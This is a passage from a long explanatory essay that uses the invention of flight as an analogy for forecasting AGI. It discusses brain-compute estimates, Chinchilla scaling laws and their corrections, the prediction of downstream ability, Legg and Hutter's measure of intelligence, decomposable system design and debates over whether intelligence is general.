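Later evidence favours his view on birds and mammals. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) reports that the complex neural circuits behind intelligence probably arose separately in the two groups. Crows can count and ravens plan for the future, so at least some advanced abilities seem to have evolved more than once. But only humans do science, and the step that other species haven't taken may be the one that matters for AGI.

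Another reader pointed out a problem with Kokotajlo's answer. If intelligence is a bundle of separate parts that different animals have in different proportions, AI developers may have to supply many of those parts themselves. That would weaken the case made by Shorty, who expects a large, simple network to be nearly enough.

### Fusion and tiny robots

For other technologies, one key variable may not set the date. One reader rewrote the dialogue to be about fusion power. In that version, Shorty thinks temperature and pressure are the key variables and that stronger magnets will solve any problems controlling the hot gas. Kokotajlo granted that control seemed to be a key variable for fusion. But he guessed that hotter gas is no easier to control, whereas more engine power makes flying easier and more computing power makes AI easier to design. He thought this made AI more like flight, though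 he didn't think the argument was decisive.

A different reader objected that the Sun is a poor standard for a reactor because it produces very little power for its volume, and a power station has to do much better. Kokotajlo then decided that fusion was not a counterexample, since engineers are not really trying to copy the Sun. This saves his argument but makes it harder to apply, because a forecaster has to know in advance whether the brain is a useful standard for AI, as bird muscle was for engines, or a misleading one, as the Sun was for reactors.

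The same reader asked about microscopic robots that could copy themselves, as cells do. A machine that placed every atom exactly would let researchers build and test such robots, but they would still have to work out what to build. Better engines helped inventors test aeroplane designs too, and they also made poor designs good enough to fly. The dispute is over how far computing power can make poor AI designs good enough.

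The reader, who also expected fairly short timelines, argued that the comparison adds little if flight shows only that computing power might make up for missing ideas, not that it probably will. Kokotajlo replied that his case for AI did not need historical examples. AI programs run on computers, so developers can test more designs with more computing power, and he thought there was separate evidence that larger networks learn better. On either view, the evidence that developers can replace ideas with computing power has to come from AI itself.

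Searching also uses computing power that Shorty wants to use for making networks larger. Training 1,000 different networks at the scale of a brain and a lifetime takes 1,000 times as much computing as training one. Kokotajlo accepted this, and said that Shorty's "shortly after" allowed for ten to a thousand times more computing than the milestone.

### Has AI reached the brain's level?

Researchers measure training in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 operations per second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Thirty years contain about 10^9 seconds, so a lifetime at that rate takes:

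10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 operations

Other estimates vary widely. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, suggested 10^14 operations per second in 1998 by extrapolating from the retina, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil suggested 10^16 in 2005. In a 2008 study of how to simulate a whole brain, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated 10^18 to model its neurons' signals and 10^22 to model the neurons' electrical behaviour in detail.

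For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10^26 operations.

| Estimate of the brain | Operations per second | Operations in 30 years | Grok 4's training compared with this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | 10^14 | 10^23 | 5,000 times as much |
| Carlsmith | 10^15 | 10^24 | 500 times as much |
| Kurzweil | 10^16 | 10^25 | 50 times as much |
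| Sandberg and Bostrom, signals | 10^18 | 10^27 | half as much |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | 10^31 | one 20,000th as much |

Companies rarely publish how much computation their training runs use, so the size of the largest runs of 2026 is uncertain. Epoch AI found that the largest runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year. One more year at that rate would bring them to about 2 × 10^27 operations, which also exceeds Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate for signals.

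Estimates of the brain's computing power span a factor of 100 million. Kokotajlo could say that doubling or halving the figure for bird muscle would hardly change his graph, but an error of this size matters a great deal. If the computing power used for training grew 4.5 times a year, it would cover a factor of ten in about a year and a half, and the whole range in about 12 years. That growth may not last, because each training run would cost far more than the one before.

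By Carlsmith's estimate, developers reached the milestone in about 2022, when Google trained its language model PaLM with roughly 2.5 × 10^24 operations. The "few years" in Shorty's forecast are therefore nearly up.

But developers did not reach that total in the way Shorty described. They trained networks much smaller than the brain on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 that the largest network was only a thousandth the size of the brain, which has at least 10^14 connections between neurons. Kimi K2, a large model released in 2025, has about 10^12 adjustable numbers, or one for every hundred of those connections. Kokotajlo deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, and allowed that the milestone might be further off than it seemed. A forecaster can therefore say that AI passed it years ago, by counting total operations, or that AI has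 not reached it yet, by requiring a network as large as the brain.

### What Kokotajlo forecasts now

Kokotajlo has since become one of the best-known advocates of short timelines. In April 2025 he and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI companies automate their own research during 2027. That November he said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave "around 2030" as his usual estimate, with a lot of uncertainty.

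In April 2026 he moved the other way, changing his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues define an automated coder as AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. Such a system would not be AGI if it could do little besides programming.

These later forecasts depend mainly on how quickly AI systems are learning to complete longer software tasks, and on how much AI might speed up AI research. Kokotajlo no longer needs to compare AI with the brain, because he can measure what the systems do.

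## Whether AI has an equivalent of the lift equation

Before their first powered flight, the Wrights knew how much weight they had to lift and could calculate how much their wings would lift at a given speed. Developers of language models can calculate something like the lift by using small training runs to estimate how well a much larger model will predict text. They have no equivalent of the weight, because nobody knows how well a model must predict text before it can do most intellectual work.

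### A formula for a model's error

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns by guessing the next one. Researchers call its error the loss. The loss for one token is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and developers average this over a lot of text. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in seven would have a loss of 1.95.

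The best-known scaling law for this loss comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss at the end of training.
- N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers in the network.
- D is the number of tokens in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text. People's choice of words is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect guesser would make errors.
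- A/N^a is the extra loss that comes from the network's limited size.
- B/D^b is the extra loss that comes from the limited amount of text.

The constants E, A, a, B and b come from measurement, as the Wrights' lift coefficients did. Hoffmann and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, fitted them to more than 400 models with between 70 million and about 16 billion parameters. They then trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. Using constants that Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, later corrected, the formula gives its loss as:

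1.8172 + 482.01/(7 × 10^10)^0.3478 + 2085.43/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.3658 ≈ 1.817 + 0.082 + 0.075 ≈ 1.97

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, so the two models needed similar amounts of computing. For Gopher the formula gives:

1.817 + 0.050 + 0.132 ≈ 2.00

A developer can therefore work out, before paying for either model, that the smaller network with more text will predict better.

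### Two sets of wrong constants

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws and recommended using ten times as much computing to train a network 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Companies built very large networks and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that, for the same increase in computing, network size and text should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

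The 2020 mistake came from the measurements. Developers usually shrink a network's learning steps over the course of a training run. Kaplan's group used the same schedule for every model, and it was designed for one long run. The losses they measured partway through were therefore higher than shorter runs with their own schedules would have reached, so training on less text looked worse than it was. Many of their networks were also small, with fewer than 100 million parameters.

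The 2022 constants had errors too. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph, and found that the reported formula fitted them badly. The program fitting the constants had stopped too early. Rounding the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28 also raised the term for limited text by about 13% at a typical amount of text. The reported constants implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should be trained on about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected constants give about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind had used and its other two methods supported.

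This error lasted two years, whereas engineers relied on Smeaton's faulty coefficient for almost 150. In both cases the form of the equation survived and the numbers changed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the rule of 20 tokens per parameter only gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers often train a smaller model on much more text because it is cheaper to run afterwards.

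### How far ahead the formula works

A formula that fits old results may still fail on new ones. Li and Maddison (2026) tested this on Hoffmann's data in *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*. The formula described the data well when they fitted it to all the runs, but its predictions were noticeably worse when they fitted it only to small runs and compared it with runs up to 50 times larger.

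Marin, a project that trains language models in public, had more success with its own scaling law. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, a description of one of its models, the team registered a forecast of the final loss for a network with 25 billion parameters trained on 600 billion tokens. The forecast used 1/300 of the computing power of the training run and came within 0.2% of the actual loss. This is AI's closest equivalent to the Wrights' 1902 glider, which they designed from measurements and then flew.

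But a good forecast of loss can still leave a developer very unsure how much computing a given loss requires. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, used the standard method to fit Hoffmann's formula to each of four published sets of training runs, including Marin's. They then looked for other constants that matched the data at least as well. At 300 times the largest run's computing power, these fits gave estimates of the computing needed to reach the same loss that differed by factors of between 14 and 146. A better search for the constants would narrow some of these ranges, but perhaps not enough. On artificial data, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible one still differed by a factor of 75.

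The two findings are compatible because loss falls very slowly as computing grows. With the corrected constants, giving Chinchilla 14 times as much computing, split evenly between model size and training text, would lower its loss from 1.97 to 1.92, or about 3%. A 3% uncertainty in the loss therefore means a 14-fold uncertainty in the computing needed to reach it. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, 14-fold growth takes about 21 months and 146-fold growth takes more than three years. Anyone who predicted when AGI would arrive from the loss it required would face this uncertainty, even if they knew the required loss exactly.

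### From loss to ability

The formula predicts a loss for Chinchilla that is only about 0.03 lower than Gopher's. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic and professional subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. DeepMind could not have calculated that gain from the formula.

A model's score on a task can stay flat and then rise rapidly even while its accuracy on individual tokens improves steadily. One reason is that many tasks require several correct tokens in a row. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model gets each one right independently. With a 50% chance per token, it gets the whole answer right about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95%, 60% of the time. Marin reports this pattern for models trained with less than about 10^21 operations, whose scores stay near chance while the probabilities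 they give to correct answers improve smoothly.

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results on 46 tasks to see how often task scores follow a simple trend as loss falls. On 18 tasks, or 39%, scores lay close to a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. On the other 28, scores fell as the models improved at predicting text, went up and down, jumped suddenly, were too noisy to interpret or showed no trend.

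The trends also depended on choices that seem minor. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one collection of training text looked better than another if the researchers measured loss on web pages, but worse if they measured it on computer code. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, went up and down in one set of experiments but followed a clean trend in another. Some of the irregularity came from the experiments rather than the tasks. BoolQ, a reading test, showed no trend in one set because the models' losses were too close together, but a trend appeared when the models covered a wider range. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods might solve many of these problems.

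Later that year, researchers at Apple got much better results. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model* *Training*, ran 130 experiments with networks of up to 17 billion parameters and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They left loss out and predicted accuracy directly from computing power:

−ln(Q) = A/C^α

Q is the share of answers that are correct, C is the number of training operations, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. For multiple-choice tests, they rescaled Q so that guessing counted as zero. If, for example, ten times as much computing halves the right-hand side, a model that starts at 0.4% correct rises to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84% with successive tenfold increases, so a simple formula can produce an apparently sudden jump.

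Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to their smaller runs and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much computing. The predictions were off by two percentage points on average. The largest average error was 5.6 points, on a set of school mathematics problems called GSM8K.

These results do not contradict those of Lourie and colleagues. The Apple group kept the training recipe constant, held the ratio of tokens to parameters at 20 for these forecasts, and extrapolated by a factor of only 6.7, which is about 15 months at the growth rate used above. It also excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance, because their results were too noisy. Developers can therefore use the method to forecast abilities that small models already show to a small degree. It cannot forecast abilities that no existing model has, and AGI may depend on some of these.

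Forecasts from the first stage of training can also miss the effects of later training. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions or solve problems. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this can change task scores substantially even when the computing used for the first stage stays the same. Two models with the same loss after the first stage can therefore have quite different abilities.

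### What would count as enough?

The Flyer and its pilot weighed about 750 pounds, so the wings had to produce about that much lift. Lift and weight are measured in the same unit, so anyone with a scale could find the lift required. There is no equivalent requirement to compare with an AI model's loss of 1.97.

Some forecasters have tried to set one by imagining an ideal judge, who reads human writing and works out whether the model could have written it. If E is the true unpredictability of human text, each token gives the judge on average L − E units of evidence, measured as the natural logarithm of the odds. For Chinchilla this difference is 0.157, so the number of tokens the judge needs to reach odds of 100 to 1 is about:

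ln(100) / 0.157 ≈ 29

If L − E were 100 times smaller, the judge would need about 2,900 tokens, roughly the length of a long essay. A forecaster could decide that a model matches people once the judge needs to read a whole scientific paper, and then use the scaling law to calculate how much training such a model would take.

The threshold is precise but hard to defend. It may be far too strict, because a report can be useful even if a judge could tell from its first sentence that a machine wrote it. The threshold's value also depends heavily on E. Besiroglu and colleagues put a standard error of 0.03 on E, which is about a fifth of Chinchilla's 0.157. That error would be many times larger than the tiny differences that matter for long texts.

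A better reply is that AGI doesn't need a single unit. If AGI means the ability to do most intellectual work, researchers can collect tasks from that work, decide what counts as doing each one well, and count how many a system can do. Employers similarly give applicants sample tasks. On this view, a broad enough collection of tasks takes the place of the aeroplane's weight, and formulas like the Apple group's take the place of the lift equation.

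The difficulty is choosing the collection of benchmarks. The Apple group's 12 benchmarks contain short tasks that a computer can mark, such as choosing the likeliest end of a sentence or writing a small program. Tsvi's doubt about benchmarks applies here, since much intellectual work takes weeks and has no answer key. An employer can rely on a short test because people who do well on it usually have many other abilities the job requires, but those abilities may not go together in a machine.

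Small differences in error rate also matter more on long tasks. If a job has 100 steps that must all be right, a worker who is 99% reliable at each step finishes the job correctly only 37% of the time, while one who is 99.9% reliable does so 90% of the time. On a benchmark of single steps, their scores would differ by less than one percentage point. Krajewski and colleagues mention that several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or wrongly marked questions, which could easily hide that difference. The calculation underestimates the success rate of a worker who notices and corrects mistakes, but short tasks hardly test that ability either.

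These objections apply to the usual collections of tasks, and researchers can build better collections with longer tasks and human markers. Such tests cost more and produce fewer results to fit a curve to. The part of AGI that involves new work is harder to test, because developers can train on any published task. Researchers can keep some tasks secret or write new ones, but they still have to judge whether a new task differs enough from the old ones.

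### What small training runs can stand in for

A small model of a wing in a wind tunnel has the same lift coefficient as the full-sized wing if the two have the same shape and Reynolds number, so the engineer can use the measured value without extrapolating.

AI developers have rules for adjusting a training run's settings so that small and large networks learn in a comparable way. But they know of no number that they could match between a small run and a large one to get the same result, and they train the large model because it will turn out differently.

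The most important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. In a wider network, each artificial neuron adds up more inputs, so the same change to every parameter has a larger combined effect. A learning rate that suits a narrow network can therefore make a wide one unstable. A set of rules called μP corrects for this. With the common training method Adam, for example, a developer who makes a network 16 times wider divides the learning rate of its inner layers by 16. The best setting for the small network is then close to the best one for the large network. Krajewski and colleagues tuned their learning rate on a small model and carried it over in this way.

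Marin's recipe also adjusts for the length of the run. It multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For the model trained on 600 billion tokens, this gives:

(2.5/600)^0.3 ≈ 0.19

The correction therefore cuts the learning rate to about a fifth. The exponent of 0.3 is part of a practical recipe, whereas the Reynolds number follows from the equations of motion.

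These rules do not always carry over everything that matters. When Marin scaled up an existing recipe to 32 billion parameters, the loss spiked many more times than it had in the 8-billion-parameter run. It also spiked more often than in trials with 70 billion parameters, so size alone does not explain the spikes. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post based on experience of training models, says that practitioners understand many such details without a good theory of them.

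The 2020 advice to train huge networks on little text was mistaken partly because it drew on networks too small to show the trend clearly. Early wind tunnel results favoured thin wings for a similar reason. Aeronautical engineers could correct their mistake by matching the Reynolds number of full-scale flight, but AI developers have to confirm their extrapolations by training the large model, much as the Wrights had to confirm theirs by flying.

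### Towards a theory of deep learning

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that a theory of neural network training is emerging, and propose calling it "learning mechanics". They admit that developers still find most methods by trial and error and that theory plays little part in everyday practice. They are optimistic partly because researchers know the rule that updates a network and can record every parameter at every step, so the obstacle is the complexity of the process rather than any hidden part of it.

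Some of this work makes exact predictions. When plain gradient descent with step size h runs in a valley of constant curvature s, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − hs. If s is greater than 2/h, each step overshoots by more than the last. In many experiments with real networks, the curvature rises during training until it reaches about 2/h and then stays near that value. With a step size of 0.01, the curvature would settle near 200. Simon and colleagues count this pattern among the simple laws that a theory should explain. They also group μP with the methods physicists use to find quantities such as the Reynolds number.

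Li and Maddison's work shows how theory can improve a scaling law. They treat training as a descent into a bowl with infinitely many directions, some steep and some nearly flat. A network with N parameters can descend only in the N steepest. If the nth direction contributes P/n^p to the loss, the directions beyond its reach add up to approximately:

P / ((p − 1) × N^(p − 1))

When p is 1.35, this falls as 1/N^0.35, which has the same form as Hoffmann's A/N^a and nearly the same exponent. A second term covers directions that the network has not finished descending, and a third covers the random error in each step. Estimating each step from a smaller batch of text increases the random error, an effect that Hoffmann's formula leaves out.

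In tests on networks of up to about 2 billion parameters, this model predicted loss better than Hoffmann's formula at up to 1,000 times the computing power of the runs used to fit it. However, it predicts only the loss, and developers still have to fit at least seven constants to measurements. The method therefore resembles the lift equation, whose form comes from general reasoning and whose coefficients come from experiments.

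Poggio and Gabrieli ask the broader question of why networks can learn at all. They argue that their first principle, that patterns worth learning are built from small parts, must hold for any function a computer can calculate efficiently. Even if they are right, the principle does not give a particular model's score on a particular task.

Simon and colleagues mention flight as a technology that developed by trial and error and then helped to motivate a theory. Their account leaves out the Wrights' measurements, which are similar to scaling laws in AI. They expect a theory of AI to reduce the tuning that training now requires and to make AI easier to control, but they do not claim that developers must wait for it before building more capable systems. One of their open problems is to predict scaling laws from first principles. The constants in these laws depend on the training text as well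 as the network, and researchers still have no simple mathematical description of the text.

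## Whether an aeroplane is a narrow or a general system

An aeroplane does little besides fly, whereas a general AI would have to draft contracts, design experiments and learn jobs that do not exist yet. Some critics therefore say that the history of flight has no bearing on how or when anyone will build such an AI. Defenders of the comparison answer that an aeroplane is more varied than it looks. The Wrights had to deal with the separate problems of lift, propulsion, structure and control, and later engineers added radio navigation and pressurised cabins. The defenders think building a mind is similar, because it also requires getting unlike parts to work together.

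### Many parts and many tasks

The defenders call a system general if it consists of many different parts, while the critics call it general if it can do many kinds of task, including some that its builders never had in mind.

A mechanical watch has many parts but only one task, which is to tell the time. It contains a spring that stores energy, a train of gears, and an escapement that releases the energy in equal steps. Watchmakers worked on these parts for centuries. Mathematicians have also found a simple system, called Rule 110, that is general. It is a row of cells, each either on or off, that changes one step at a time. A cell's next state depends only on its present state and those of its two neighbours, so eight cases describe the whole system. With enough cells and time, it can carry out any calculation that a computer can.

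Having many parts therefore does not make an aeroplane general in the critics' sense. It does have some breadth in that sense, since airlines and air forces used the Douglas DC-3 of the 1930s to carry passengers, freight and parachutists, and to tow gliders. But all these tasks involve moving a load through the air, and a pilot decides where to go and what to do in an emergency, whereas AGI would have to do the pilot's job as well.

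This difference affects whether a builder needs a theory. The Wrights could test for the lift they needed. An AI developer who works by trial and error can test a system only on tasks that somebody has thought of, but a general system has to cope with other tasks too. Trial and error might still produce a general system, but the developer would find it harder to tell that it had.

Counting tasks does not solve this problem. In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, to do about 600 tasks, including playing games and describing pictures, though it was generally worse at them than networks built for one purpose. O'Reilly's *Closer to AGI?* asks how many tasks would be enough, and whether anyone could list them all. *General intelligence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, looks instead at the distance between tasks. A system that can drive red cars needs almost no change to drive blue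 ones, but one that plays noughts and crosses would need much more change to recognise cats. People are "not perfectly general" by this standard, since they learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus. But they worked out special relativity, which nothing in their evolution had prepared them for.

Demski and Tsvi disagreed about how much a long list of tasks shows about general intelligence. Demski thought AI had moved beyond systems that are good only for what their builders intended. Tsvi partly denied that doing a huge variety of tasks is connected with general intelligence. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, Tsvi describes abilities as a space in which present systems fill a region with fewer dimensions than the whole, as a flat sheet can cover any area without filling any volume.

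### Legg and Hutter's measure

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter gave the critics' sense of "general" a mathematical form in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). After surveying some 70 informal definitions, they took intelligence to be an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their earlier *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* explains that the range has to include possibilities nobody can wholly anticipate. The formula is:

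Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π, which can be a person or a machine.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze, that gives the agent observations and rewards. The sum runs over every environment that a computer could simulate, as long as the total reward has a fixed limit.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
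- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment.

Each extra bit halves an environment's weight. Suppose one agent gets the full reward in a single environment that takes three bits to describe, and nothing anywhere else. A second agent gets the full reward in a hundred environments of ten bits each, and nothing anywhere else. Their scores are:

1 × 2^(−3) = 0.125

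100 × 2^(−10) ≈ 0.098

The agent with one ability scores higher. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward agents that follow Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects this reason for the weights. Someone who wants to know whether an AI can do most human work would weight each environment by how much of that work it represents.

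The highest possible score goes to AIXI, an agent Hutter defined mathematically that no real computer can run. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they thought a definition of intelligence should not include limits on time and computing power. Nobody can calculate K for every environment either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) says the definition is unsuitable for testing real agents directly, and uses randomly generated programs as a sample of environments instead. For the comparison with flight, AIXI shows that a short description of general intelligence can exist without giving an engineer anything to build, because the difficulty is in being general with limited resources.

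### Why the number of parts affects the date

An aeroplane's many parts do not make it versatile, but they do matter for timing. Suppose AGI needs five parts, such as memory and planning, and each has an 80% chance of working within ten years. If these chances are independent, the chance that all five will work by then is:

0.8^5 ≈ 0.33, or 33%

A forecaster can therefore expect each part to succeed and still think the whole will probably fail. If a part's chance of success is the same every year, an 80% chance over ten years is about 15% a year. The median wait is then a little over four years for one part and nearly 13 years for all five.

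Persistence greatly improves the odds, which fits Demski's point that AI researchers can keep trying. After 20 years, each part would have a 96% chance of working, and all five together would have an 82% chance. Demski argued that an AI could lack some human abilities and still be good enough at research to speed up the search for the rest. If two particular parts were enough for that, the chance of having both within ten years would be 64%. Tsvi agreed that AI could speed up the research but thought it unlikely to do much more than double the pace, because most researchers never have even one idea of the kind that is missing.

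The 33% also depends on how the forecaster divides the problem. Someone who lists ten parts and gives each an 80% chance gets 11%, and someone who lists twenty gets 1%, with no change in the facts about AI. A forecaster who makes a longer list therefore has to raise the individual estimates. If a part with an 80% chance is split into two independent, equally likely halves, each half must have a chance of about 89%.

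When Cayley separated lift from thrust, he made it possible to work on the aeroplane's parts one at a time. Lilienthal could study wings without an engine, and Manly could improve an engine without a good wing. Herbert Simon explained the advantage of this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers who build watches of 1,000 parts and have to stop whenever a customer telephones, which makes any unfinished assembly fall apart. One builds each watch in a single run. The other makes stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and then joins ten of those to finish the watch. If the chance of a call is 1% each time they add a part, the first watchmaker handles about 2.3 million parts for every finished watch, and the second about 1,200.

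Simon called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions inside its parts are much stronger than those between them. An aeroplane is a good example, because a wing designer needs to know the engine's weight and thrust but can ignore the timing of its valves. Over a short period such parts behave almost independently, but over a longer one their weak interactions can add up. The Comet, a British jet airliner that entered service in 1952, had a pressurised cabin whose metal skin stretched slightly on every flight. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, and investigators found that the repeated stretching had caused metal fatigue, although the cabin pressure had been safe on any single flight.

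Parts that separate cleanly from one machine can also be reused in another. Brooks thinks human-level AI will need a different kind of system, as a rocket is a different kind of vehicle from an aeroplane, but he accepts that aeroplanes and rockets share some technology. Some of today's work on AI could therefore be useful even if he is right.

### Does intelligence divide in the same way?

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a mind as a set of interdependent subsystems, many of which specialise in internal functions, as the heart does. A heart supplies the whole body rather than helping with one particular activity such as hunting, and an animal without one dies. If the parts of a mind are like this, a developer who has four out of five parts may have nothing that works.

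Yudkowsky uses the eye as an example of a system with five parts. If the genes for the retina, lens, cornea, iris and optic nerve each occurred independently in 20% of people, only one person in 3,125 would have a complete eye. Evolution therefore has to spread a part through the species before it can add others that depend on it, and each part has to bring some immediate advantage. Human designers can plan several parts together, so Yudkowsky expected AI to begin as a crude but complete mind.

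He thought AI researchers had suffered from "physics envy", the search for one simple process that would explain all of intelligence. A neural network was generic because people could train it on many kinds of problem, but he didn't think such a method could substitute for a mind on its own. He also warned designers against leaving out parts that seemed unnecessary. An early AI might appear not to need the brain's circuitry for recognising faces, for example, but evidence from brain injuries suggests that people use the same circuitry to acquire other kinds of fine visual expertise. Cayley could name the functions of a flying machine before anyone had built one, but researchers still disagree about how to divide a mind into parts.

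In Eric Drexler's scheme, according to a summary of *Reframing Superintelligence*, each task has its own AI service, and creating a new service is itself a task. When somebody needs something new, one service can train another or combine several existing ones. The collection could then do any task, although no single service could.

In *Comments on CAIS* (Comprehensive AI Services), Richard Ngo objected that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into anything that could compete with a unified agent. He also doubted that people could specify the parts and the connections between them. Networks that learned a whole task were already outperforming systems whose designers had chosen the intermediate steps. He thought this was because people do not understand how the best cognitive structures work.

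Developers have since moved towards training the parts together. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, written more than four years after Drexler's report, criticises the report for neglecting foundation models. Developers train these large networks on a very wide range of data and then adapt them to particular tasks, instead of training a separate model from scratch for each one. The breadth of these models counts against Yudkowsky's low opinion of single methods, though a trained network may contain specialised subsystems that nobody designed.

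If one training method supplies several parts, their chances are no longer independent. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a single method will supply all five, and that otherwise each part has an independent 50% chance. Each part then has the same 80% chance as before:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8

But the chance of getting all five is much higher:

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5^5 ≈ 0.61, or 61%

This nearly doubles the earlier figure of 33% without making any single part more likely. But developers lose the advantage Simon described. The Wrights could change the Flyer's engine and keep its wings, but a developer who retrains a network to improve one ability can damage others.

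### Aeroplanes and bird jobs

A 2022 satire, partly written by GPT-3, applies the critics' standard to aviation. Its narrator calls birds the only known "general flight" machines and is unimpressed by aircraft. The narrator objects that no aeroplane has ever caught a goat and thrown it off a cliff like an eagle, or pushed a rival's eggs out of a nest like a cuckoo chick, and that none can stay as steady as a hummingbird in rough air. The narrator concludes that "bird jobs", such as carrying messages and cargo, are safe from aircraft for the foreseeable future.

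Aircraft did take over carrying messages and cargo, though they still cannot do what the eagle does. The satire is a good answer to anyone who thinks a machine must match all of nature's abilities before it can transform a field. *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) makes the same point about offices. Word processors never covered everything a secretary did in the 1960s, but they changed the job almost beyond recognition. The essay questions whether general intelligence is a coherent scientific idea, but predicts that a machine that covers enough tasks will replace workers anyway, partly because many intellectual tasks come in bundles.

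One reader of the satire said that engineers could build an aircraft that drags a goat off a cliff and digests it for fuel, but nobody would want to, because ordinary fuel is better. A machine may therefore lack an ability only because nobody wants it. Another reader pointed out that birds heal, an advantage aircraft have never matched. A third applied the comparison to AI, saying that people will remain better at some things, such as humour and controlling their bodies, because they are specialised for them, but that most other abilities do not depend on these.

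That last claim needs evidence for each missing ability. An aeroplane has no use for a cuckoo's skills, but an AI that cannot learn from its mistakes at work lacks something that most jobs require. The satire also jokes that aeroplanes cannot navigate by themselves, so pigeons might find work as pilots. People did that work, using judgement that the machine lacked. Aircraft transformed transport without becoming general, and AI could likewise transform most offices before anyone builds AGI.

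### A threshold or a matter of degree

Some people who worry about AI think that generality is all or nothing. One of them compares it to a computer's ability to run any program, which a system either has or lacks. On this account, a general mind can model something entirely new and use that model to plan. People can hear the rules of an unfamiliar game and work out tactics before they play, whereas other animals mostly learn by trying things and being rewarded.

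The same writer thinks language models work differently. If a user tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for a calculation, the model can put the invented name into a pattern it has learned for variables. Its more impressive answers might come from larger and more abstract patterns, without any ability to create new patterns. The writer admits this is hard to check from outside, because a model with enough patterns would look general on almost any test. A newly general system might also seem unremarkable at first, just as people lived as hunter-gatherers for thousands of years after their brains had reached modern size.

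Critics replied that computers passed the threshold for running any program decades ago, and adding planning software did not make them generally intelligent. The writer answered that this ability is only a precondition, and that the missing part is a way of planning with any new model. Others saw a range of abilities where the writer saw a line. People can reliably follow only a few dozen steps of conscious reasoning, and they need years of education to do advanced physics. One critic thought it strange to give GPT-4 a zero for general intelligence, and suggested a different mathematical comparison:

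1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r)

The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 5 when r is 0.8 and 10 when r is 0.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1. Steady improvement in r can therefore produce a sudden-looking rise in the total well before r reaches 1.

Flight had a threshold, but aeroplanes also improved by degrees. The Flyer had enough power to stay up in 1903, but the Wright brothers did not fly 24 miles without landing until October 1905. If general intelligence also has a threshold, rising test scores are a poor guide to when AI will reach it. AGI could come earlier or later than the scores suggest, so belief in a threshold does not by itself support a short timeline. The writer who defended the threshold doubted that anyone would cross it by making language models larger.

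### Are people general?

Critics who contrast a narrow aeroplane with a general mind assume that the human mind is general. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, 2026) denies this, arguing that evolution fitted people for a limited set of tasks and that people fail to notice their blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, but an ordinary computer can easily beat him, so the paper concludes that he is good at chess only by human standards.

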